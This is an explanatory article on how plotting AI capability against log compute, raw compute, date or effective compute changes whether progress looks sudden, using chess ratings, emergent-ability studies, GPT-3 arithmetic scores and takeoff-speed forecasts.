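# How the choice of input axis changes the apparent sharpness of AI capability curves

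## Capability curves and the inputs they are plotted against

A capability curve plots how well AI systems perform against some quantity that went into building or running them. The vertical axis shows performance, such as a chess rating or the share of test questions a model gets right. The horizontal axis, or input axis, shows a quantity such as computing power, money, or the date. Researchers use these curves to judge how fast AI is improving and to project where it will be in a few years. They disagree about whether the curves show sudden or gradual progress, and much of their disagreement comes from their choice of input.

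Computer chess is a useful example because its record is long and fairly simple. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects results from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program could play a full game on an IBM mainframe, to the 2019 computer world championship. It plots ratings against date, computing power against date, and ratings against computing power.

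The ratings are on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's score in a game. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, gives the expected score of a player who leads by d points as 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 0.76 for a 200-point lead. Only the gaps are meaningful, and they would not change if every player improved by the same amount, so a sixty-year curve needs an anchor. Thompson and colleagues used games against humans up to 2006 and games between computers after that, when no human could keep up.

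On average the programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year. Their computing power, measured in positions searched per second, grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo points, based on a line fitted to 31 programs that accounts for 88% of the variation in their ratings (R² = 0.88).

Multiplying the two rates gives 242 × 0.14, or about 34 points a year, which is close to the programs' actual gain of 37.6. The curve therefore looks nearly the same plotted against date or against computing power, provided the computing-power axis is logarithmic. On a log axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. If an input grows by a steady percentage each year, every year takes up the same width on its log axis, just as it does on a date axis.

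Plotting the same programs against raw computing power gives a very different curve. Computing power rose by a factor of about 10^8 over the period, and on a linear axis the last tenfold increase fills 90% of the width. The first seven tenfold increases, worth roughly 1,700 points on the fitted line, occupy the leftmost tenth. The curve therefore rises almost vertically and then looks nearly flat, and a reader might conclude that chess programs made one sudden leap and then stalled.

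A log axis can also make a curve look sharper. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) derive a curve in which a model's accuracy on a test climbs very gradually against raw training compute and more abruptly against its logarithm.

Chess strength follows the logarithm of computing power because a chess program searches a tree of possible moves, and the tree grows exponentially with depth. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a game with ten options at every move, where looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million. Each extra move of lookahead multiplies the computing needed by a constant factor. They found that linear gains also need exponentially more computing well outside games. In weather forecasting, for example, each tenfold increase in computing at the US weather agency went with a drop of about a third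 of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of its three-day temperature forecasts.

The 242 figure deserves some caution, because two series that both climb steadily for sixty years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. When Thompson and colleagues compared changes instead of levels, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of only 93 points, with an R² of 0.03. At that rate, growth in computing would account for about 13 Elo points a year, roughly a third of the observed gain. They consider this a harsh test, since programmers need time to exploit new hardware, and they cite engineering evidence for a larger effect. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. Most likely, computing power mattered a great deal, and the 242 figure also includes the effect of some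 of the better programming that arrived in the same years.

The vertical axis, Elo rating, is also logarithmic. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) points out that chess progress described in papers as "linear" could equally be called exponential if it were measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. On the chess averages, those odds improved by about 24% a year, and by a factor of four for each tenfold increase in computing.

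### The candidate inputs

The simplest input to state is a model's parameter count, the number of values inside the model that training adjusts. The count doesn't measure how much data the model was trained on, so two models of the same size can differ a lot in ability.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The largest training run of known size that Epoch AI lists is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that growth rate, a decade would cover seven orders of magnitude. A decade in chess covered 1.4, so a year corresponds to five times as many orders of magnitude for language models as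 for chess.

Inference compute is the computation that a finished system uses on a task. The chess figures are about inference compute, since positions per second measure how fast a program searches during a game, so they aren't evidence about training. Developers can increase a language model's inference compute by letting it reason for longer or giving it many attempts at the same problem. One trained model can therefore have several scores, which will appear in a vertical line on a plot against training compute alone.

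Developers decide how much money to spend, but spending does not always rise with computing power. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of chess hardware peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue was playing Kasparov, and then fell while ratings kept rising. A plot of chess ratings against hardware cost therefore bends back, with weak programs and much stronger later ones at the same cost. For language models, spending and computing power have so far risen together. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates imply 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth reported, although the chip figure only covers the years since 2023.

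Calendar time isn't strictly an input, because the passage of time alone doesn't improve a program. It stands in for everything else that grew over the same period. It is very convenient to use because a system's date is nearly always public, while the other quantities often are not. For example, Thompson and colleagues went through around 200 papers from a protein-structure competition and could extract computing figures for only five models.

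Research effort is the labour and experimental computing that people put into improving AI, usually added up over time. It is separate from the compute used in any one system. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis of artificial general intelligence by AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, distinguishes the computation used to search among possible designs, which is part of research effort, from the computation used to train one system and to run it. Good data on research effort over time are scarce. Thompson and colleagues leave labour in the residual of their chess model, the part that computing power doesn't explain, having argued that labour changed little by comparison.

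The last candidate, effective compute, tries to account for both hardware and algorithms by multiplying training compute by a factor for how much algorithms have improved. Chess offers a similar example, although there better algorithms reduced the compute needed to run a program rather than to train one. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess algorithm on a single 100 MHz personal computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware.

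For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the factor as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method reaches some level of performance with training compute C, and a new method reaches the same level with C / f(C), then the gain is f(C). A new method that needs a tenth of the compute has a gain of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also uses the reverse view, in which compute stays fixed and the new method gets a higher score.

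The C in brackets means that the gain can depend on scale. A method that gives a threefold gain in a small model may give a bigger gain in a large one, in which case no single multiplier is correct.

Unlike the other inputs, effective compute also includes a multiplier based on measured performance. If a new algorithm produced a leap in ability overnight, the multiplier would rise, and the system would move right on the plot as well as up. The curve would therefore hide some of the suddenness. Effective compute may suit an analyst studying how ability responds to it, but it is a poor choice for someone who wants to know whether a new algorithm could surprise them.

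### Three meanings of "sudden"

People care about suddenness in AI mainly because it affects warning and prediction. Warning depends on whether weaker systems show a danger before stronger ones make it serious, and whether there is time to respond. Ord worries that AI systems that speed up AI research would bring larger gains with each release, and so take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. Prediction depends on whether past trends hold. If they do, developers and governments can use them to see roughly what is coming. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, separates these two concerns by treating speed and continuity as different properties of progress, with continuity as a measure of surprise.

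Even that division leaves room for confusion, because the word "sudden" can refer to any of three claims about a curve.

In the strictest sense, a capability curve is sharp if it has a jump, meaning that performance skips over some range of values however finely the input is varied. This is hard to establish from real systems. They are released one at a time, so any plot of them is a set of separate points, and a gap between two neighbouring points may only mean that nobody built a system in between. Ord's larger gains per release are gaps of this kind. They could leave society without warning even if the underlying curve had no jump.

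A steep rise is a weaker claim than a discontinuity, because the curve passes through every value but does most of its climbing within a small part of the axis. A convenient measure of steepness is the transition width, the stretch of the input over which performance goes from 10% to 90% of its range. For a chess program's expected score against an opponent who never improves, going from 10% to 90% requires a gain of about 763 Elo points. By Thompson and colleagues' averages, that gain takes about 20 years, a third of the period their data covers. It also takes a little over three orders of magnitude of computing power, or about 40% of a log axis that spans the whole record. On a raw axis of the same span, a climb that began at a thousand times the starting level would fit into less than 2% of the width. Whether chess programs overtook this opponent steeply or gradually therefore depends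 on the input axis.

The remaining claim is that progress departed from its trend. AI Impacts defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that puts some measure well above an extrapolation of past progress. It sizes the departure by the number of years the old trend would have needed to reach the same level. By that standard, it finds a discontinuity in 2007 in a list of computer chess ratings, equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress. The method requires judgment about how to extend the old trend, and measuring in years makes time the input axis. Suppose a chess team had moved overnight to hardware ten times as fast. The fitted line gives the program 242 extra points. Plotted against time, that is a jump of more than six years of average progress, but plotted against log computing power, the program is exactly on trend.

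One of the three claims can be true while another is false. Growth can be extremely steep and still follow a trend that is easy to extrapolate, and a curve shaped like a staircase jumps repeatedly but is easy to predict after the first few steps.

According to the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, the older debate about AI moved from whether progress would be fast or slow to whether it would be continuous. The essay quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects merely very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, with a gap between them that is probably years long. The order of the two is a separate claim from the length of the gap, which concerns how steep progress is when plotted against calendar time. The essay adds that the definition of continuous progress doesn't require a gap of years. Someone could expect the same order with a gap of three weeks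 and still call the progress continuous.

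## What changing the input axis can and cannot do to a curve

Write a system's performance as y = f(x), where x is an input and f is the capability curve. The input grows over time, so x depends on the date t, and performance on a given date is f(x(t)). By the chain rule of calculus,

dy/dt = f′(x) · dx/dt.

The performance gained per year is the product of f′(x) and dx/dt, where f′(x) is the slope of the capability curve, or the performance gained per unit of input, and dx/dt is the units of input gained per year. A year of fast progress can come from a steep part of the curve, fast growth in the input, or both, and a plot of performance against the date cannot show which.

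The rule becomes simpler if x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, because one unit of x is then one order of magnitude. Suppose a capability needs W orders of magnitude to go from 10% to 90% of its range, and compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year. The rise then takes

years = W / g.

If g varies, the formula needs its average over the rise.

Both numbers can be very uncertain. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His best guess is that the second system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, so W is 4. He thinks effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold, and could grow a hundredfold, each year. The formula gives 5.7 years at the lower rate and 2 years at the higher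 one. His full report, from the funder Coefficient Giving, simulates the growth instead of assuming a rate and gets a median of 3 years, which works out to about 1.3 orders of magnitude a year.

Davidson also considers a much smaller W. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and tripling a model's size would take roughly ten times the compute if its training data grew in proportion. If a difference of that size is enough, W is 1, and the range shrinks to between six months and 1.4 years. W could also be larger, because AI may be so much better suited to some tasks than others that it automates the first 20% long before the rest.

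### One curve on several axes

Consider an invented capability that follows a logistic curve, a symmetrical S-shape, in log compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, note that several studies have fitted this kind of curve to real benchmark results. Let the transition width be one order of magnitude, and let c be a model's training compute divided by the compute at which the score reaches 50%. The score is then

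p = 1 / (1 + c^(−1.91)).

The score rises from 10% at 0.32 times the midpoint compute to 90% at 3.2 times, a tenfold increase in compute. Over that range, the odds of success rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. The exponent is therefore about 1.91, since 10^1.91 is about 81.

The rise takes 1.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for frontier language models, and 7.1 years if compute grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, as in computer chess. If a laboratory goes from 0.32 to 3.2 times the midpoint in a single scale-up, the whole rise happens in one release, and nobody sees a model with a score in between.

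On a linear compute axis, the curve loses its symmetry. The score rises from 10% to 50% over 0.68 units of c, but takes another 2.16 units to reach 90%. The curve rises quickly and then tapers off, and its steepest point moves from a score of 50% down to about 24%.

Whether the linear plot looks sharper than the log plot depends on where the axis ends. Suppose the models range from a millionth of the midpoint compute up to 3.2 times the midpoint. On a log axis the rise takes up the last 15% of the width, after a long flat stretch, and looks sudden. On a linear axis it takes up 90% of the width and looks gradual. Now let developers train models with another hundred times as much compute. The rise still takes up 12% of the log axis, but less than 1% of the linear one. A linear axis thus makes the newest capabilities look gradual and the older ones look abrupt, even if all of them have the same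 curve. (The log axis has its own distortion: even a score that rises in a straight line with parameter count bends upward on it, as Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) shows.)

### Steady growth and changing growth

It's easy to assume that a curve that looks sudden against log compute might look gradual against the date. Under steady exponential growth this can't happen. If compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then

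log C(t) = log C(0) + g·t,

so log compute and time differ only by a constant factor and a starting point. Switching between them changes the numbers printed along the axis and leaves the curve where it was. The chess-speed and language-model-speed versions of the example would look identical on the page, with 7.1 years marked under one rise and 1.4 years under the other. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to respond in time, but it isn't a difference in shape.

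To change the shape, one of the axes has to show raw compute, or the growth rate itself has to change. Differentiating the chain rule once more shows the effect of a changing growth rate:

d²y/dt² = f″(x) · (dx/dt)² + f′(x) · d²x/dt².

If log compute grows steadily, the last term is zero and the curve bends the same way on both axes. If that growth speeds up, the last term is positive, and capability plotted against the date can bend upward even where it is a straight line against log compute. Anyone who sees such an upturn therefore needs to check whether growth in log compute sped up before concluding that returns to compute have improved.

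Here is the example under four patterns of growth.

| Growth of training compute | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 50% to 90% | Total years | Curve against the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 5x a year | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Same S-shape as against log compute |
| Slowing: 5x a year, then 2.5x after the midpoint | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | S-shape with a stretched top |
| Stepped: no growth, then tenfold at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | Flat, then a vertical step |
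| Accelerating: 5x a year, then 100x after the midpoint | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | S-shape with a compressed top |

Training compute has grown fairly steadily so far. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4.4-fold a year for AI models since 2010, close to the fivefold rate for frontier language models since 2020. At 4.4-fold, the example would take 1.6 years instead of 1.4. Log training compute and the date have therefore been nearly interchangeable as axes.

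There are reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than the overall supply, but Epoch AI expects total chip production to constrain them more tightly once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute. The table's slowing case assumes that training compute eventually grows only as fast as chip sales. Longer training runs have also contributed 1.4-fold a year to growth, and Epoch AI estimates that they will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year, and the example would take 1.8 years.

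Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the chain rule to the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. They treat the horizon as a function of effective compute, which grows at the rate of training compute growth plus the rate of algorithmic efficiency growth. The horizon's growth rate is that sum multiplied by the percentage gain in horizon from each 1% gain in effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve because developers spend compute on experiments. Since the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, their model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth would halve the horizon's growth.

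OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts that AI will reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For 80% success, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown.

This forecast's weakest assumption is probably that compute limits algorithmic progress and research labour doesn't. If AI systems could do much of the research themselves, progress might continue at its old pace even as compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes this feedback.

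Stepped growth can have the same long-run average as steady growth. A laboratory that trains a model with ten times as much compute every 1.4 years averages about fivefold growth a year. The scores the public sees depend on where those models fall on the curve. Models at 0.1, 1 and 10 times the midpoint compute would score about 1%, 50% and 99%. Models at 0.32 and 3.2 times the midpoint would jump from about 10% to about 90%, with no score in between.

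The accelerating case uses Davidson's upper figure of a hundredfold a year. It matches the steady case up to the midpoint, so someone who had watched the score climb from 10% to 50% over eight or nine months would have needed data on the input, not just the scores, to expect the next 40 points in three months.

### What survives a change of axis

Suppose an analyst replaces the input x with u = h(x), where h is a continuous, strictly increasing function such as the logarithm. Then u increases whenever x does, without skipping any values. Points on the plot move left or right but keep their heights and their left-to-right order.

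A continuous, strictly increasing change of input axis, such as from compute to log compute, neither removes nor creates jumps. Suppose the score is close to 30% just below some amount of compute and close to 70% just above it. Changing the axis only moves points sideways, so it can't fill in the missing scores. It can't create a jump either, because reversing the change, which is also continuous and strictly increasing, would then have to remove that jump. If a model's score really does skip values as compute rises, the log axis isn't the cause.

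The guarantee doesn't apply to stepped growth, because compute there is not a continuous function of the date. The curve in that example has no jump against compute but has one against the date because compute itself jumps, as it did when the imagined chess team moved overnight to faster hardware.

Changing the input axis also preserves the order in which a curve reaches different levels, and the order in which two capabilities reach a given level if both curves use the same axis. If models need less compute to learn to find security flaws than to learn to exploit them, this stays true on a log axis, a linear axis, or any other relabelling. Christiano's expectation that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI is also a claim about order.

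Changing the input axis can also stretch or compress a dip, but it can't remove one. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points to tasks where performance falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply. The score gain from each model to the next, measured in points, also stays the same. Researchers can therefore check Ord's worry about larger gains with each release without first choosing an axis, as long as the axes they are considering put the models in the same order.

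Changing the input axis can change a curve's slope, curvature and transition width. Replacing x with h(x) divides the slope at each point by h′(x), which can move the steepest point, as it did in the example. It can bend a straight line, as it does when the chess ratings are plotted against raw computing power instead of its logarithm. It can also make the transition take up as large or small a share of the axis as the analyst likes.

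*Modelling Continuous Progress*, an essay on how AI might come to improve itself, uses a logistic curve with an adjustable steepness, d, to distinguish a steep rise from a jump. The curve is continuous for every finite d and becomes a step only when d is infinite. In a discussion below the essay, its author adds that steep enough growth could still be a "practical discontinuity", because a single project with a lead of a few months might pull away from everyone else. That term describes what outsiders experience, and the relevant axis for them is the date.

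### Why a straight line is not a prediction

Changing the input axis can turn any continuous, strictly increasing curve y = f(x) into a straight line. Using u = f(x) as the new input gives y = u, a line with a slope of one. This is a legitimate change of axis because f is itself continuous and strictly increasing.

An analyst cannot use the line alone to predict the next model's score. To place that model on the new axis, they need the value of f at its compute, which is that same score.

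The same problem can arise with formulas that seem more plausible. The logistic example stays within about a percentage point of the power law p = c^1.91 up to 0.32 times the midpoint compute, where the logistic gives 10% and the power law gives 11%. At the midpoint, the logistic gives 50% and the power law gives 100%. Two analysts with data only on the weaker models could each choose an axis that straightened their own formula, and they could not determine from those data which formula was right.

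This problem seems to occur in real tasks. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) measures success rates finely enough to detect progress in models that nearly always fail. It plots log(−log p), where p is the success rate, against log parameter count and sorts tasks by whether the result is a straight line, a convex curve or a concave curve. All three look like exponential growth at the point where performance first becomes noticeable. On five of eight in-context learning tasks the curve was concave, so success rose faster than the straight-line scaling law predicts.

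A fitted curve, straight or not, is more convincing if the analyst chooses the axis and formula before seeing the later results. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The predictions held up well. Their axis, based on models' scores on other benchmarks, gave much better predictions than raw training compute did.

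### One path through several inputs

So far the curve has had only one input, but performance depends on several, including parameters, data, algorithms and compute, so f should be written f(x₁, x₂, …). Thompson and colleagues use the chain rule for several inputs, which sums one term for each input.

If a plot shows only x₁ while x₂ changes too, the slope of the plotted curve is

dy/dx₁ = ∂f/∂x₁ + ∂f/∂x₂ · dx₂/dx₁.

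The first term is the effect of x₁ alone, and the second is the effect of x₂ to the extent that x₂ rose alongside x₁. In the chess example, the second term is the part of the 242 Elo points that probably came from better programming.

The curve thus records one path through the possible combinations of inputs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) plots results against training compute and against parameter count. The curves have similar shapes, which the paper attributes to most model families of the time increasing the two inputs roughly in proportion. The similarity would end if developers scaled them differently.

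Meta's Llama 3 family followed a different path. Its models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all trained on the same body of text, so compute rose because the models got bigger, and the data stayed fixed. A standard formula for a language model's average prediction error, given by Ruan and colleagues, shows why this matters:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + e,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Raising N shrinks the first term but leaves the second where it is. Returns to compute therefore fall off sooner than they would if N and D grew together.

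Whitfill and colleagues saw signs of this when they plotted log time horizon against log compute for Llama 3.1 and for Qwen 2.5, a model family from Alibaba. The plot was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude but levelled off at the top. They then replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same error with the best balance of parameters and data. After this change, a single common slope could explain 94.9% of the variation, up from 90.6%. Some of the levelling-off probably came from how those models balanced parameters and data. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the evidence as decisive, because it covers only two families and some of the bend remained.

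*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a skill appears at all can depend on whether a network is made wider or deeper. The researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Single-layer networks were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide they were, while networks with three or more layers could learn to do so. Two networks of similar size can have very different scores, depending on whether the extra parameters went into width or depth, and relabelling the parameter axis cannot put them on the same curve.

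### Too few models to tell a jump from a steep rise

Even with a single input and a known path, the gap between two neighbouring models limits how wide a rise can be, but not how narrow. If the models score 10% and 90%, both a smooth curve and a jump fit the two points.

The gaps between models can be large. The models in Google's PaLM family have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so each step up is about 0.9 orders of magnitude. If compute rises in proportion to parameters, the logistic example could give these models scores of 0.2%, 10% and 87%. Plotted as three points, these scores would look like a breakthrough at the largest size, although the underlying logistic curve is the same as before.

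Smooth formulas can also be much steeper than the example. Slides for a Stanford (2026) lecture on emergent abilities derive the probability of getting a whole sequence of tokens right from a smooth scaling law. With the constants the lecturer chose for illustration, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% while parameter count grows by only about 36%. Testing for a jump there would require models much closer together in size than those most developers build.

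Ruan and colleagues make the same criticism of the debate over emergent abilities. A smooth but fast-rising curve can look discontinuous when it is plotted from five models spread over many orders of magnitude. They collected 77 models from 21 families and re-examined four tasks that earlier researchers had labelled emergent. With that many points, the results followed smooth S-shaped curves.

Wei accepts that performance might well look smooth if researchers had models of every size. He doesn't think this removes the problem, because the curve would still be flat up to some threshold, and extending the flat part wouldn't predict the rise. He argues that some abilities can't be predicted even from models with half the compute. In the logistic example, a model with half the midpoint compute already scores 21%, which is a fairly clear signal. That model would score only 1% if the transition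 were about 0.3 orders of magnitude wide, or five months at fivefold annual growth. Wei's argument therefore doesn't require a jump, because a steep rise could leave forecasters with almost as little warning.

Testing more model sizes will settle the curve's shape only if each size has a dependable score, which isn't always the case. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of their addition networks at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, depending on whether the networks had learned the skill. Plotting a single seed's scores across sizes could show either a sudden leap or a nearly straight line, depending on the seed. The average score and the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually.

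The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful networks appeared abruptly. Layers come only in whole numbers, so no one can test a network with two and a half layers to see whether the change is gradual.

They found a similar split in language models. After they scrambled the final layers of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times, its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell into two clusters, while a model three times larger consistently scored around chance or better. The clusters also appeared when they measured the model's error on a continuous scale, so pass-or-fail scoring didn't create them. They used small models and only partly retrained them, because training a large model dozens of times costs too much. Nobody has run the same test on frontier models, for which a plot usually shows one training run at each size, so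 a jump between two points could be partly luck.

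## The case for training compute on a log scale

A developer chooses how much compute to spend on a model before training it, and learns the model's error and test scores only afterwards. Training compute is therefore an axis on which someone can place the next model before it exists. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, use the standard estimate

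C ≈ 6ND,

where C is training compute and, as before, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, here counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

Developers also scale models by multiples, about eightfold per step in Google's PaLM family and, as Wei notes, about twofold in its LaMDA family. On a linear training-compute axis ending at the largest PaLM model, the seven smaller GPT-3 models would all fall within the first 1% of the axis.

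The other argument for a log scale comes from pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. Leaving aside the part of the error that no model can remove, loss falls roughly as a power law in compute:

L = a · C^(−k).

If loss follows a power law in compute with exponent −k, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−k), whatever the starting point. If k were 0.05, every tenfold increase would cut the loss by about 11%. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, researchers have seen loss follow such trends over more than seven orders of magnitude. Equal distances on a log compute axis therefore correspond to equal proportional reductions in loss, the quantity that training directly reduces.

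A power law behaves the same way at every scale. If a skill appears abruptly at some amount of compute while the loss falls smoothly, the abruptness must come from how the skill depends on the loss. Some researchers therefore prefer loss as the axis.

### Emergent abilities on a log axis

Much of the argument over log axes concerns the plots in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey by Wei et al. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a plot, the score stays close to the level of random guessing up to some scale, then rises well above that level.

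The main examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model gets no further training. The paper plots results on eight tasks for five model families: GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The tasks include arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The paper also covers techniques that help only above a certain scale, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

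| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10^19 | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Benefit from chain-of-thought on maths word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
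| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

The last task shows how a flat line can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size with a different design. PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

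The log axis doesn't make every task's curve look sharp. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, by hand and labelled 67 emergent, but nearly 60 others improved smoothly with scale.

The compute threshold for an ability can also differ between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance with less training compute than the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which did not beat chance. The survey suggests better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. A plot against raw compute leaves both out, so a threshold measured on one family may be wrong for another.

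### Smith's straight line

In 2023 the economist Gary Smith, writing for Mind Matters, argued that the log axis could create such thresholds by itself. He imagined a model whose accuracy follows

Y = 25 + 0.3X,

where Y is the percentage of correct answers and X is the number of parameters in billions. On a linear axis this is a straight line, and anyone with two small models could predict every larger one perfectly. On a log axis the same line looks nearly flat at first and then shoots upwards. Smith said he didn't know whether this or some other formula described real models.

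The apparent threshold in his example depends on the largest model plotted. If u is the base-10 logarithm of X, then Y = 25 + 0.3 × 10^u, which is exponential in u. If the plot starts near zero parameters, a tenth of the total rise in Y occurs by the time X reaches a tenth of the largest model's size, so the last order of magnitude always contains 90% of the rise. When the largest model has 10 billion parameters, accuracy seems to take off at about 1 billion. Adding a model with 100 billion parameters moves the apparent take-off to about 10 billion.

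Some readers complained that the line eventually passes 100%, as it does at 250 billion parameters. In Mind Matters' *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2*, Smith replaced it with a curve that has diminishing returns and never exceeds 100%. The new curve climbs quickly and then tapers off on a linear axis, but on a log axis it still seems to rise suddenly past about 10 billion parameters. Smith called both graphs sensible, since the log axis shows the effect of percentage changes in model size. He objected to the inference that the performance of large models could not have been predicted from small ones.

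The revised example is weaker support for calling the threshold an illusion, because a curve with a ceiling has a fixed scale. The curve Y = 100 − 75e^(−0.004X), for instance, starts at 25% with the same slope as Smith's line. It goes from 10% to 90% of its climb between about 26 billion and 576 billion parameters, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. Adding larger models to the plot doesn't change that range. The rise is continuous and easy to predict for anyone who knows the formula, but for a developer who scales by multiples, it does happen at a particular size.

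To answer the objection about log axes, Wei replotted the GPT-3 arithmetic results from the survey on a linear axis and found that the sharp rise between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters was still there, although harder to read. He also defended the log axis as the default because it matches how developers build models.

### Testing both sides on GPT-3's arithmetic

Smith and Wei disagree about whether small models' performance can predict that of large ones, and published scores make it possible to check. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports results for eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each arithmetic test had 2,000 problems, and only exact answers counted. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, so their compute is proportional to their parameters, and a straight line fits the scores equally well against either.

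The table below shows scores predicted for the two largest models by a straight line fitted to the six smallest, which have up to 6.7 billion parameters. The line's input is either the parameter count or its logarithm. The last row uses TriviaQA, a trivia quiz from the same paper. All figures are percentages of correct answers, with solved examples in the prompt.

| Task | 13B, linear forecast | 13B, log forecast | 13B, actual | 175B, linear forecast | 175B, log forecast | 175B, actual |
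|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 22 | 12 | 56 | 256 | 18 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | 1.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 17 | 1.5 | 80 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.1 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 27 | 1.7 | 94 |
| Four-digit addition | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 26 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 111 | 8.9 | 29 |
| TriviaQA | 93 | 59 | 58 | 1,032 | 89 | 71 |

Neither axis makes arithmetic predictable. The linear forecasts are far too low for three-digit sums and impossibly high for multiplication. The log forecasts are too low for every arithmetic task at 175 billion parameters, usually by a wide margin. The log axis does much better on the trivia quiz, where its forecast for the 13-billion-parameter model is within two points of the actual score, while the linear forecast is 93%.

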